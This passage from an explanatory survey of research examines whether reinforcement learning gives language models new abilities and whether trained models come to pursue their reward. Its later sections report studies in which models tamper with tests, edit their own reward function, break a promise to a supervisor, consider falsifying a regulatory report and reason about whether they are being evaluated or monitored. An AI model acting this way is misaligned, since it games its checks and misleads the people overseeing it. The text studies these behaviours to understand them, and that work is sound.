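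They also measured how likely the base models were to produce the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already have written them. They concluded more broadly that current outcome-based training helps models find correct reasoning paths more efficiently but does not add new ones. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's outputs did extend the range of problems it could solve.

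DeepSeek's own account of R1-Zero partly supports this. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the base model had seen a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so it could produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning selected the good ones.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If training mostly reweights what the base model already does, some of the gain should be available without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, follow this idea and draw responses from a sharpened version of the base model, using no training and no reward. To sharpen a distribution, raise the probability of every response to a power $\alpha$ greater than one and normalise:

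$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}$$

A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely at $\alpha=4$.

Lowering the temperature also sharpens the distribution, but it works on each token separately. In the earlier two-token example, A is the more probable first token, but the most probable whole response begins with B. Suppose A has one best continuation and six less likely ones with equal probabilities. Sharpening only the first token with $\alpha=4$ gives A a probability of 84%, whereas sharpening whole responses gives B 83%. Sampling from the sharpened distribution over whole responses takes extra computation at run time because it depends on the probabilities of complete responses.

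The method does without a reward only in the sense that nobody supplies one. If the reward of a response is defined as the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, the tilted distribution becomes

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

before normalising, so $\alpha=4$ corresponds to $\beta=1/3$. Like majority voting, sharpening favours what the model already finds likely, and it helps only if the model's likely responses tend to be correct. A trained model that performs no better than its sharpened base would have gained nothing from the verifier that sharpening couldn't supply. A model that starts solving problems where the base model's favourite response is wrong must have learned something from the reward.

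### Whether longer training helps

In ProRL, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that after prolonged reinforcement learning, a model could solve some problems that its base model kept failing despite extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest that both results are right, but for different stages of training.

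Their analysis follows the scores (logits) that a network turns into token probabilities. If the advantage of token $v$ is measured against the average reward, the expected change in its score comes to

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v]=\eta\,\pi(v)\,A(v)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi(v)$ the token's current probability and $A(v)$ its advantage. A rare token barely moves even if it is excellent, because the model hardly ever samples it.

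A model might begin a solution in one of three ways. A bad opening has probability 0.50 and never works, a decent one has probability 0.49 and works 60% of the time, and the best one has probability 0.01 and always works. The average reward is 0.304, so the decent opening has an advantage of 0.296 and the best has an advantage of 0.696. Training raises each opening's score in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its probability, so the decent opening's score rises about 20 times as fast as the best one's. Yao and colleagues call this the exploitation stage, and a model that stops training here has become narrower.

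Later, the bad opening has disappeared, the decent one has probability 0.97, and the best has probability 0.03. The average reward is now 0.612, slightly above the decent opening's reward, so the decent opening's score falls and the best opening's score rises. In this exploration stage, the model moves towards solutions that were rare in the base model.

Yao and colleagues confirmed the two stages in a toy simulation. Their account can explain ProRL's results, but it describes only single choices among known tokens. The second stage also happens only if the model still occasionally samples the best opening. If that opening's probability fell to one in a billion during the first stage, no realistic amount of training would restore it.

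### Combining steps that the model already knows

A trained model may also solve new problems simply because it has become more reliable at each step of the solution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four algebraic systems presented in unfamiliar forms, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for 100 steps on single-operation problems, then tested them on problems requiring two to five operations in a row.

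If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes five independent steps with probability $0.3^5=0.0024$. Raising the rate per step to 70% gives $0.7^5=0.168$, 69 times as high. In the experiments, the product of the single-step success rates predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse even as the average improved.

Wang and colleagues consider this a new capability. They treat a problem as out of reach if the model fails in all of 128 attempts, and as feasible if it succeeds at least one time in eight, so training moves five-step problems of this kind from out of reach to feasible. But a success rate of 0.0024 gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. Researchers who sampled that many attempts would credit the base model with the same ability and describe the training as reweighting. Both descriptions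 are correct, and they differ only in how many failed attempts are enough to call a problem out of reach.

A language model normally gives every possible response some probability above zero, so with enough attempts it would write any solution, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Allowing unlimited attempts therefore can't settle the disagreement, and a solution can only count as new relative to a practical number of attempts.

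### A case of new strategies

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which they could check every step. They trained a small network from scratch on an artificial grammar whose rules replace a letter with a string, such as b with dff, or turn the string back into the letter. The training text contained only single rule applications. In the reinforcement learning phase, the network received a long string and had to reduce it to the letter it was generated from. It earned a reward of 1 if it used the right format and ended with the right letter, even if some of its steps were invalid.

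The researchers limited each answer to 256 tokens. On harder problems, reducing the string one rule at a time would take too long, so the network needed shortcuts. They tested 16 problems at each of five levels, with these results for the network before reinforcement learning:

| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
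| 256 | 50% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the network reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts, including problems from levels 4 and 5, which were harder than any it had trained on. The original network failed all of its more than 16,000 attempts at each of those levels, so its average success rate there was probably below 0.02%.

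Because the grammar is known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could classify every step. At first, the network got better at applying single rules. From about iteration 5,000, it increasingly merged several rules into one step. For example, given rules that turn ae into c and bc into a, it learned to turn bae directly into a. By about iteration 12,500, these merged steps were more common than single rules, and the network reused the same ones across problems. Later it also began to apply independent rules at the same time.

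They also trained a network by rejection fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate only the successful responses. It improved faster at first but then levelled off. Its responses also contained many shortcuts, but most were invalid. Rejection fine-tuning reinforces everything in a successful response, including a wrong step that happened to do no harm, whereas GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose two of eight responses succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. Rejection fine-tuning still teaches the network to use the shortcut, because half of the responses it imitates contain it. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely, because it is more common among the failures.

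This is good evidence that outcome rewards can produce strategies that are practically absent from the starting model. However, the starting model already had the components of these strategies, and when the researchers varied the initial training, the strategies depended on whether it had taught the network to chain reductions together. The training problems were also graded by difficulty, with 60% at the easiest level, so the network had successes to learn from. The main result held for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, when simplifying logical circuits. After training, 16 attempts were enough for it to find valid shortcuts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training, and it applied them to a type of problem that had never required them in training.

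### Agents that search for information

Some problems can't be solved by repeating a short attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to look up the director and then use the name in a second search. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts with at most $T$ rounds of tool use in each. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitating expert solutions to the same questions. The table gives the number of problems solved, out of 100 of each type, with 64 attempts and up to five searches per attempt.

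| Type of problem | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning lets agents solve more questions in which one search depends on another, but the evidence is weak. After training, the agent solved five of these questions that it had missed before and missed one that it had solved. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance 22% of the time if training made no difference. In mathematics, which it was not trained on, the agent gained three problems and lost three, so changes of this size occur without any real improvement. There is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning does better than imitation on the dependent questions. The agent trained by reinforcement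 learning solved nine that the imitation-trained agent missed, and missed only one that the imitation-trained agent solved.

They also found that training shifted the agent towards strategies it already had, and mainly improved how it used the information it retrieved rather than what it searched for. This makes the dispute less clear-cut, because on their account the agent came to solve new problems by reweighting existing strategies.

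### The model's earlier training

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) suspected that the narrowing comes from supervised fine-tuning, the stage that DeepSeek skipped for R1-Zero. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and applied reinforcement learning to each copy. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs failed to improve.

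Reinforcement learning applied directly to the model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first fine-tuned on one worked solution per problem, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. On harder, competition-style problems, direct reinforcement learning worked less well until the original training text included an additional 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning. A model four times as large did not gain much more from reinforcement learning.

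This can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' study also went straight from base model to reinforcement learning, and their curves still crossed. Bansal and colleagues tested only up to 32 attempts, and many of the crossings came after more than that. Their base model was also much weaker, which left more room for improvement at every $k$.

The experiments suggest that training mainly reweights existing behaviour when a strong base model already solves most of the test problems occasionally and training is fairly short. New behaviour appears when the model can do the parts of a task but seldom the whole, gets some reward early on, and trains long enough to build on it. Companies train current commercial models on far more varied tasks than any of these experiments used, and they usually do not release the base models needed for a comparison.

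### Selection stored in the weights

Reweighting makes training resemble selecting among a model's answers in advance. On the problem that a base model solves in 2% of attempts, the optimal trained model succeeds in 53%. Reaching 53% without training would take about 37 attempts and a perfect verifier. The trained model needs only one attempt and no verifier, because the verifier's judgments were used during training to adjust its weights. DeepSeek-R1's training includes this selection as an explicit step, in which the model is fine-tuned on its own best responses.

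Like a network trained to imitate best-of-n, such a model can reproduce flaws in the selection process used in training, even though it does no search when it answers. If the tests used in training had a bug, training may have made programs that exploit the bug more common, along with correct programs. Switching off a run-time check can't stop these exploits, because the model doesn't use one.

Reinforcement learning can produce strategies that can't be found by selecting among a fixed model's outputs, because each update changes what the model will write next, and so what the reward can act on. In the grammar experiment, the original network made more than 16,000 attempts at each level, and at the two hardest levels none was worth selecting. Training with the same kind of reward still led to solutions at those levels, so the objective shaped behaviour that the original network practically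 lacked.

Training a network on outcomes doesn't necessarily make it aim at the objective. A network may turn `bae` into `a` because updates strengthened that step whenever it helped, without representing the reward or weighing the step against alternatives. It might equally have learned an internal measure of progress that makes it choose such steps. Both networks would solve the same problems and have the same pass@k curve.

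## Experiments on whether models come to pursue their reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that people too readily assume reinforcement learning produces networks that pursue high reward.

### Turner's argument

Turner starts from what the reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithms, the weights $\theta$ change after a response $y$ by

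$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the response more probable, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The reward affects the update only through the advantage $A(y)$, which the training program computes and the network never receives as an input. Reward therefore strengthens whatever computation produced a good response, even though that computation need not have involved reward.

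Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations active at that moment, which presumably concern rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates. But if no plan involving the button ever led to an update, training has given the robot no reason to press it.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing a model that pursues reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce animals that care mainly about it.

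Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which account for most reinforcement learning on language models. The argument would not apply to LeCun's planner, which computes its costs while choosing an action and is designed to minimise them.

### When a learner might come to value reward

The essay drew many replies. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Whether it is depends largely on whether the learner predicts reward when it chooses. In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how a future AI might work like the human brain, considers agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it. If programmers connect such an agent's reward function to a button on the wall, he writes, the agent will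 generally want them to press it, much as an animal wants an addictive drug after a few doses.

The few doses matter because an agent that had never experienced the button might foresee that pressing it would change what it cares about, and avoid it, as many people avoid cocaine. So even these learners end up with goals that depend on what happened to them in training.

Another reply is that reward and goal always coincide in the red-object example, whereas real rewards differ from the intended task in small ways nearly everywhere. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that if a reward depends only on visible behaviour, a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught. Suppose breaking a rule earns 1 point if nobody notices and loses 5 points otherwise. If the checker catches nine in ten careless violations but only one in ten careful ones,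 careless violations average −4.4 points, careful ones average +0.4, and obedience scores 0. Training then favours distinguishing violations that get caught from those that don't. Byrnes doesn't think this distinction is too complicated to learn, since game-playing systems learn that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue.

Byrnes thinks the argument applies to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, and he did not think this was true of 2025 models. He expects that a system trained to write scientific papers would want to impress the people grading them rather than write good papers, but he leaves the question open.

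Language models undermine one of Turner's original points. The robot cannot think about reward early in training because it has no concept of it yet. A language model has already been trained on text about graders, exams and reward functions when reinforcement learning begins. Its chain of thought can therefore mention the grader in the first batch, and if the response scores well, training makes such thoughts more common. Turner now accepts this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously.

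### Task, score or habit

Suppose a company trains a model to repair programs, rewarding it when the tests pass, and the trained model repairs nearly every program it is given. The model may aim to produce working programs, or to produce whatever the grader rewards. Or it may have no aim and have only picked up habits that went with reward, such as adding a check for empty input. Its ordinary behaviour fits all three explanations, but under each one it would behave differently if someone changed the situation.

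| Change | Aims at the task | Aims at the score | Follows habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that the grader now rewards something else | Carries on as before | Switches to what the grader rewards | Carries on as before |
| The model can read the grading program | Reads it, if at all, to understand the task | Looks for whatever passes | Ignores it, unless reading graders is one of the habits |
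| Passing the tests and repairing the program need different actions | Repairs the program | Passes the tests | Does whatever resembles past successes |
| The old techniques no longer work | Looks for new ones | Looks for new ones | Keeps using the old ones |

A model may write a test's expected answers into its program because that worked before, so cheating on tests is not enough to show that it aims at the score. Turner would call a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably preferred getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He distinguishes this from finding unintended ways to complete a task.

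A fourth possibility is that training made the model more likely to imitate an AI that will do anything for reward, one of many kinds of character that language models learn from text. Its behaviour would then follow the grader, so the table can't distinguish this from aiming at the score. But the behaviour would come from a learned persona, and a different prompt might bring out a different one.

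### Training models that cheat

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) was an early test of whether a model would pursue its score over its task. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step to edit its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This fits Turner's prediction, but a model that cared only about its score might also never think of editing its reward function, so the low rate doesn't show that Claude was indifferent to its score.

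*Countdown-Code* (2026) studies how cheating starts by tracking both the true reward and the reward used for training as several Qwen models undergo reinforcement learning. In two of the models, cheating began when the true reward stopped rising, and in two others when it fell. The timing suggests that a model starts cheating when it becomes hard to improve honestly, although the cheating could equally have caused the falls. The models also cheated on programming problems outside the training task, from HumanEval and LeetCode, though less often on the harder LeetCode problems. This rules out a habit tied to the original puzzles, but not one triggered by visible tests, which the new problems also had.

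*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a broader effect. Rewarding a model for unintended behaviour led to misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues interpret this as the model treating the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. But the model adopting a persona would explain the result at least as well. Practising cheating may have made the model more likely to play a character who cheats, and such characters also behave badly in other ways.

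Experiments in which the prompt permits the cheating help to decide between these readings. In a technique called inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove the instruction when they use the model. One of two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes that how much of the behaviour remains depends on how far training has to move the model. Suppose a model cheats on 5% of tasks normally and on 90% when the prompt allows it, and training raises the rate to 95% under whichever prompt it uses. Training adds 90 percentage points of cheating without permission but only 5 with it, so there is less to carry over to other prompts. As this account predicts, instructions that elicited the behaviour more strongly left less of it after training.

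The other *Inoculation Prompting* paper (2025) found that the instruction works only if its meaning fits the trait, and that inoculated models still very occasionally gave misaligned answers. These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues also applied the technique to reward hacking, and Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can leave undesirable behaviour behind.

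The remedy is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewarded cheating just teaches a model to pursue reward. The same conduct can earn the same reward with or without permission, but it generalises differently. This supports Turner's view that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns. It also favours the persona explanation, because cheating with permission is little evidence of a model's character. The result is still compatible with a weaker form of score-seeking, because a model that cheats with permission does what the user wants as well as what the grader rewards, so it never has to choose the grader over the user.

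### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct way to tell these explanations apart is to change the grader and keep everything else the same. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research (which tests AI systems for deception) and OpenAI, tried to do this without telling the model anything in the prompt.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a model from late in a training run that was asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata revealed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But models also recognise such set-ups as tests, which is a good reason not to reveal the grader's preference in the prompt. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, so even choosing the user over the grader can be a way of seeking reward.

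The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides describing what various parties prefer. Their first attempt covered one party at a time and failed. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what a grader likes may assume that users like it too.

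The final design therefore makes two parties disagree:

1. Choose two interchangeable ways of writing the same code, such as building a list in one line (a comprehension) or step by step (a loop).
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks and compare how often they write comprehensions.

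If $R$ is the rate of comprehensions, the gap in favour of the grader is

$$R(\text{grader: comprehensions, users: loops})-R(\text{grader: loops, users: comprehensions})$$

A model that writes comprehensions 90% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second has a gap of 60 percentage points. A model with a fixed habit has a gap of zero, however strong the habit, and one that follows users has a negative gap. Imitation can't easily produce a gap either. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show a model acting on those preferences, and each copy gets equal amounts of text about both styles.

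To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap favoured the party each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers blame that model's training, partly because the model they started from already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but it means that a gap in favour of the grader doesn't prove by itself that the grader is a model's main target, and that changes in the gap are better evidence.

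### The gap during reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and preceded any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions.

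Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap grew during training whether the grader was paired with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. It changed comparatively little between pairs that did not include the grader, so the model had not just become more responsive to documents about authorities in general. The gap clearly grew on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on two of the four main sets, including the more realistic agentic exercises.

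A second experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
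| Late | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it had read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it more dishonest. It broke far fewer promises when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. In a second scenario, which tempts the model to falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

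A narrow habit can't explain these results, because the model could not have known from training which side the invented documents would say the grader took. The researchers also considered and rejected two other explanations for the trend: that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, and that they reason for longer and so have more chance to recall them.

A more awkward possibility is that coding tasks remind the late checkpoint of graders, so it recalls the grader's preference more often than the other party's and acts on the only preference it recalls. In one published transcript, the model recalls only the grader's preference. In another, it recalls both, notes that leadership would regard a broken promise as a failure, and breaks the promise anyway. The researchers picked both transcripts by hand, so these examples don't show which pattern is more common.

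These results all come from a single training run. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

### Models trained to cheat, measured the same way

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models, one based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. Both had learned to tamper with tests when Redwood trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues measured them with the same documents as before. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for the gpt-oss model, but only from 2 to 15 for the Kimi model. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the training had affected the gpt-oss model more deeply.

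The documents did not discuss tampering with tests, and a model that had learned only to tamper with tests would have no reason to change how it builds lists. The training must therefore have taught the gpt-oss model something more general about graders. It remains unclear whether this is a goal or a persona, since a model playing an AI that cares only about its score would also switch to list comprehensions.

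### Reasoning about the grader without learning to cheat

The o3 run is informative about personas because cheating seems to have played little part in it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied part of the same run and observed very little successful reward hacking in the training environments. They also found no sign of a villainous persona, and no misaligned behaviour on some of the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. Yet the model reasoned more and more about how someone might grade or monitor it, which they call metagaming. This makes it unlikely that models attend to graders only because they have learned the persona of a cheat, though a milder persona, such as a diligent exam candidate, would still be consistent with the results.

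One comparison changes only the incentive. Before answering test questions, the model learns that its deployment will be blocked if it scores above a certain threshold or, in the other version, below it. During training, the model came to mention being in an evaluation much more often, but only in the version where a high score blocks deployment. Longer reasoning can't explain every rise in metagaming, because metagaming also rose in the report-falsifying scenario, where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

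*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a forum post, argues against treating such reasoning as a special phenomenon. Any capable language model will consider what process produced the text it receives, and if most of its past tasks came with a grader, it is reasonable for it to suspect one. This objection weakens evidence based on counting mentions of graders, since a model could conclude that it is being graded and still do what the user asked. For instance, in a scenario where the model could mislead a safety board, metagaming rose but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. The objection applies less to the experiment with promises. Both copies of the late checkpoint faced the same task and had equal reason to suspect a grader, but they broke the promise at very different rates depending on what they believed the grader would reward.

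## Evidence from inside the network and the chain of thought

Two different computations could have produced the broken promises. The late o3 checkpoint might have compared its options by how the grader would score them, or training might have left it with a reflex that goes straight from "the grader likes finished tasks" to finishing the task. Its behaviour would be the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which one happened.

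### The definition of a mesa-optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Later studies of planning refer back to this definition. Training is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches for weights that do well on its objective. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below"), and the standard it uses to rank its options is its mesa-objective. Training keeps whatever internal standard led to good results, so nobody writes the mesa-objective, and it may differ from the reward in new situations.

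The definition depends on a system's algorithm rather than its behaviour, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser even though it reliably keeps water in the bottle. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads a system to pursue a coherent objective, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

To show that a network fits the definition, an investigator would have to find:

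1. *Candidates.* The network represents several possible outputs or plans before it commits to one.
2. *A score.* Something in the network rates the candidates by how well they serve an objective.
3. *A choice that depends on the score.* If someone changes the scores and leaves the candidates alone, the output changes.

The score is the hardest to establish, because many numbers in a network could be mistaken for one. If token probabilities counted, even a language model with random weights would be a mesa-optimiser. The definition is meaningful only if the score reflects what a candidate would achieve.

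Researchers mainly use probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier that they train to read some fact from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. In an intervention, they change the activations and record what happens to the output. Probes alone are weak evidence of how the network produces its output, because a fact can be readable from the activations without affecting the output.

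### A network that plans in Sokoban

The most complete evidence comes from a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied this network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It learned the game by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves, with no built-in planning procedure or world model. It runs its three layers three times before each move, which gives it some time to compute.

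Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the network would later push a box off that square and in which direction. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board itself. The predicted directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps at the start of a game, the routes matched its later moves better with each round of computation.

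The researchers then designed 200 puzzles that the network could solve by walking a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They altered the activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route with the direction of that route. In the last layer, this made the network take the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 28% for random changes of the same size. Rerouting a box worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4% for random changes. In the first layer, rerouting a box worked only 56% of the time.

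The network therefore represents plans and acts on them. Bush and colleagues have weaker evidence that it evaluates those plans. In their examples, it plans an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, took apart another network of the same design and worked out much of the procedure. The network has grids of activations with one number per board square, and most grids stand for a direction. A high number in the "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right. The plan develops like this:

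1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets and start short pieces of route beside them.
2. Other weights extend these pieces a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a piece runs into an obstacle, a negative number appears at that end and spreads back along the route, which erases it and lets another emerge.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

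In a puzzle with two equally good routes, the slightly stronger one usually took over within two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They also understood the procedure well enough to get a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 puzzle, by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4.

The network clearly contains candidates, and its choice among them depends on how strongly each is active. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that this strength also serves as a score. Positive numbers pass back along a route from targets and negative ones from obstacles, much as a value function in reinforcement learning passes back the worth of an outcome. They conclude outright that mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist, and that this network is one.

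But the strength of a route, which serves as its score, does not reflect its length, even though the training reward deducted 0.1 points for every step and the network tends to take short routes. Short routes usually win because they take less time to grow and so connect first, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. No part of the network rates routes by length, though an observer would conclude from its behaviour that it aims for short ones. The network does appear to rate routes by whether they join a box to a target without hitting anything. That fits the definition, if one accepts that a single number can be both the plan and its score, but it is a narrow objective that makes sense only in Sokoban.

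An earlier paper from the same group, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, found that the plan predicts moves about 50 steps ahead. It also found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives it more time to compute, and that training encourages this.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In an earlier paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They gave it puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to judge without considering later moves. They then used activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from another position and measures how much the output changes. Replacing the activations on squares where later moves in the best line land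 had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. For example, if the line ends with a rook capturing on a certain square two moves later, the activations on that square already matter to the choice of first move.

This is evidence of a plan that affects the network's choice of move, but not of a search. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers alternative sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

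A network that looks ahead may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether the network's look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It concluded that learned priors, roughly habits about which moves tend to be good, can override look-ahead. An investigator who found candidates and a score inside a network would therefore still have to check that they determine what it does.

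### Planning towards a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes a rhyming couplet, it often picks the rhyme first and writes towards it, rather than improvising until the last word and then looking for a rhyme. They trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku using 30 million features, components that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used it to form hypotheses about which features led to which output, then tested these on Haiku itself.

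In one couplet, a man sees a carrot and has to grab it, and Claude's second line compares his hunger to a starving rabbit. At the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, features for the rhyming sound had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

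This shows that Claude has candidate words and that its choice depends on which one is active. The evidence that it scores them is much weaker. The rhyme features bring up words that fit, which is different from rating words that are already there. The injections even suggest that Claude doesn't rate the words afterwards. In one poem, the first line ended in "light". After the researchers injected "green", Claude wrote a smooth line about a meadow that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. If Claude had checked whether the planned word rhymed, it should have rejected it, although the injection may have been too strong for any check to stop.

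Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their features missed some of them. Their tracing method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they describe come from that quarter.

Other language models give mixed results, and some can evidently write decent couplets without planning them. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. A probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. To test whether a model causally relied on this information, Ma and Rui replaced activations with those from a couplet with another rhyme and checked whether the output switched to that rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. *What's the plan?* (2026)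 reports that researchers could steer the rhyme at the line break in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Qwen-3 models begin the second line with little planning.

Rhyme planning, where it occurs, need not come from reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on poems already favours a model that anticipates the end of the line, as the energy-based account of next-token prediction would suggest. The plan to end on "rabbit" also guides Claude's choice of words for only one line, whereas a standing goal would guide its choices in one task after another.

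### Reward and strategy in newer models

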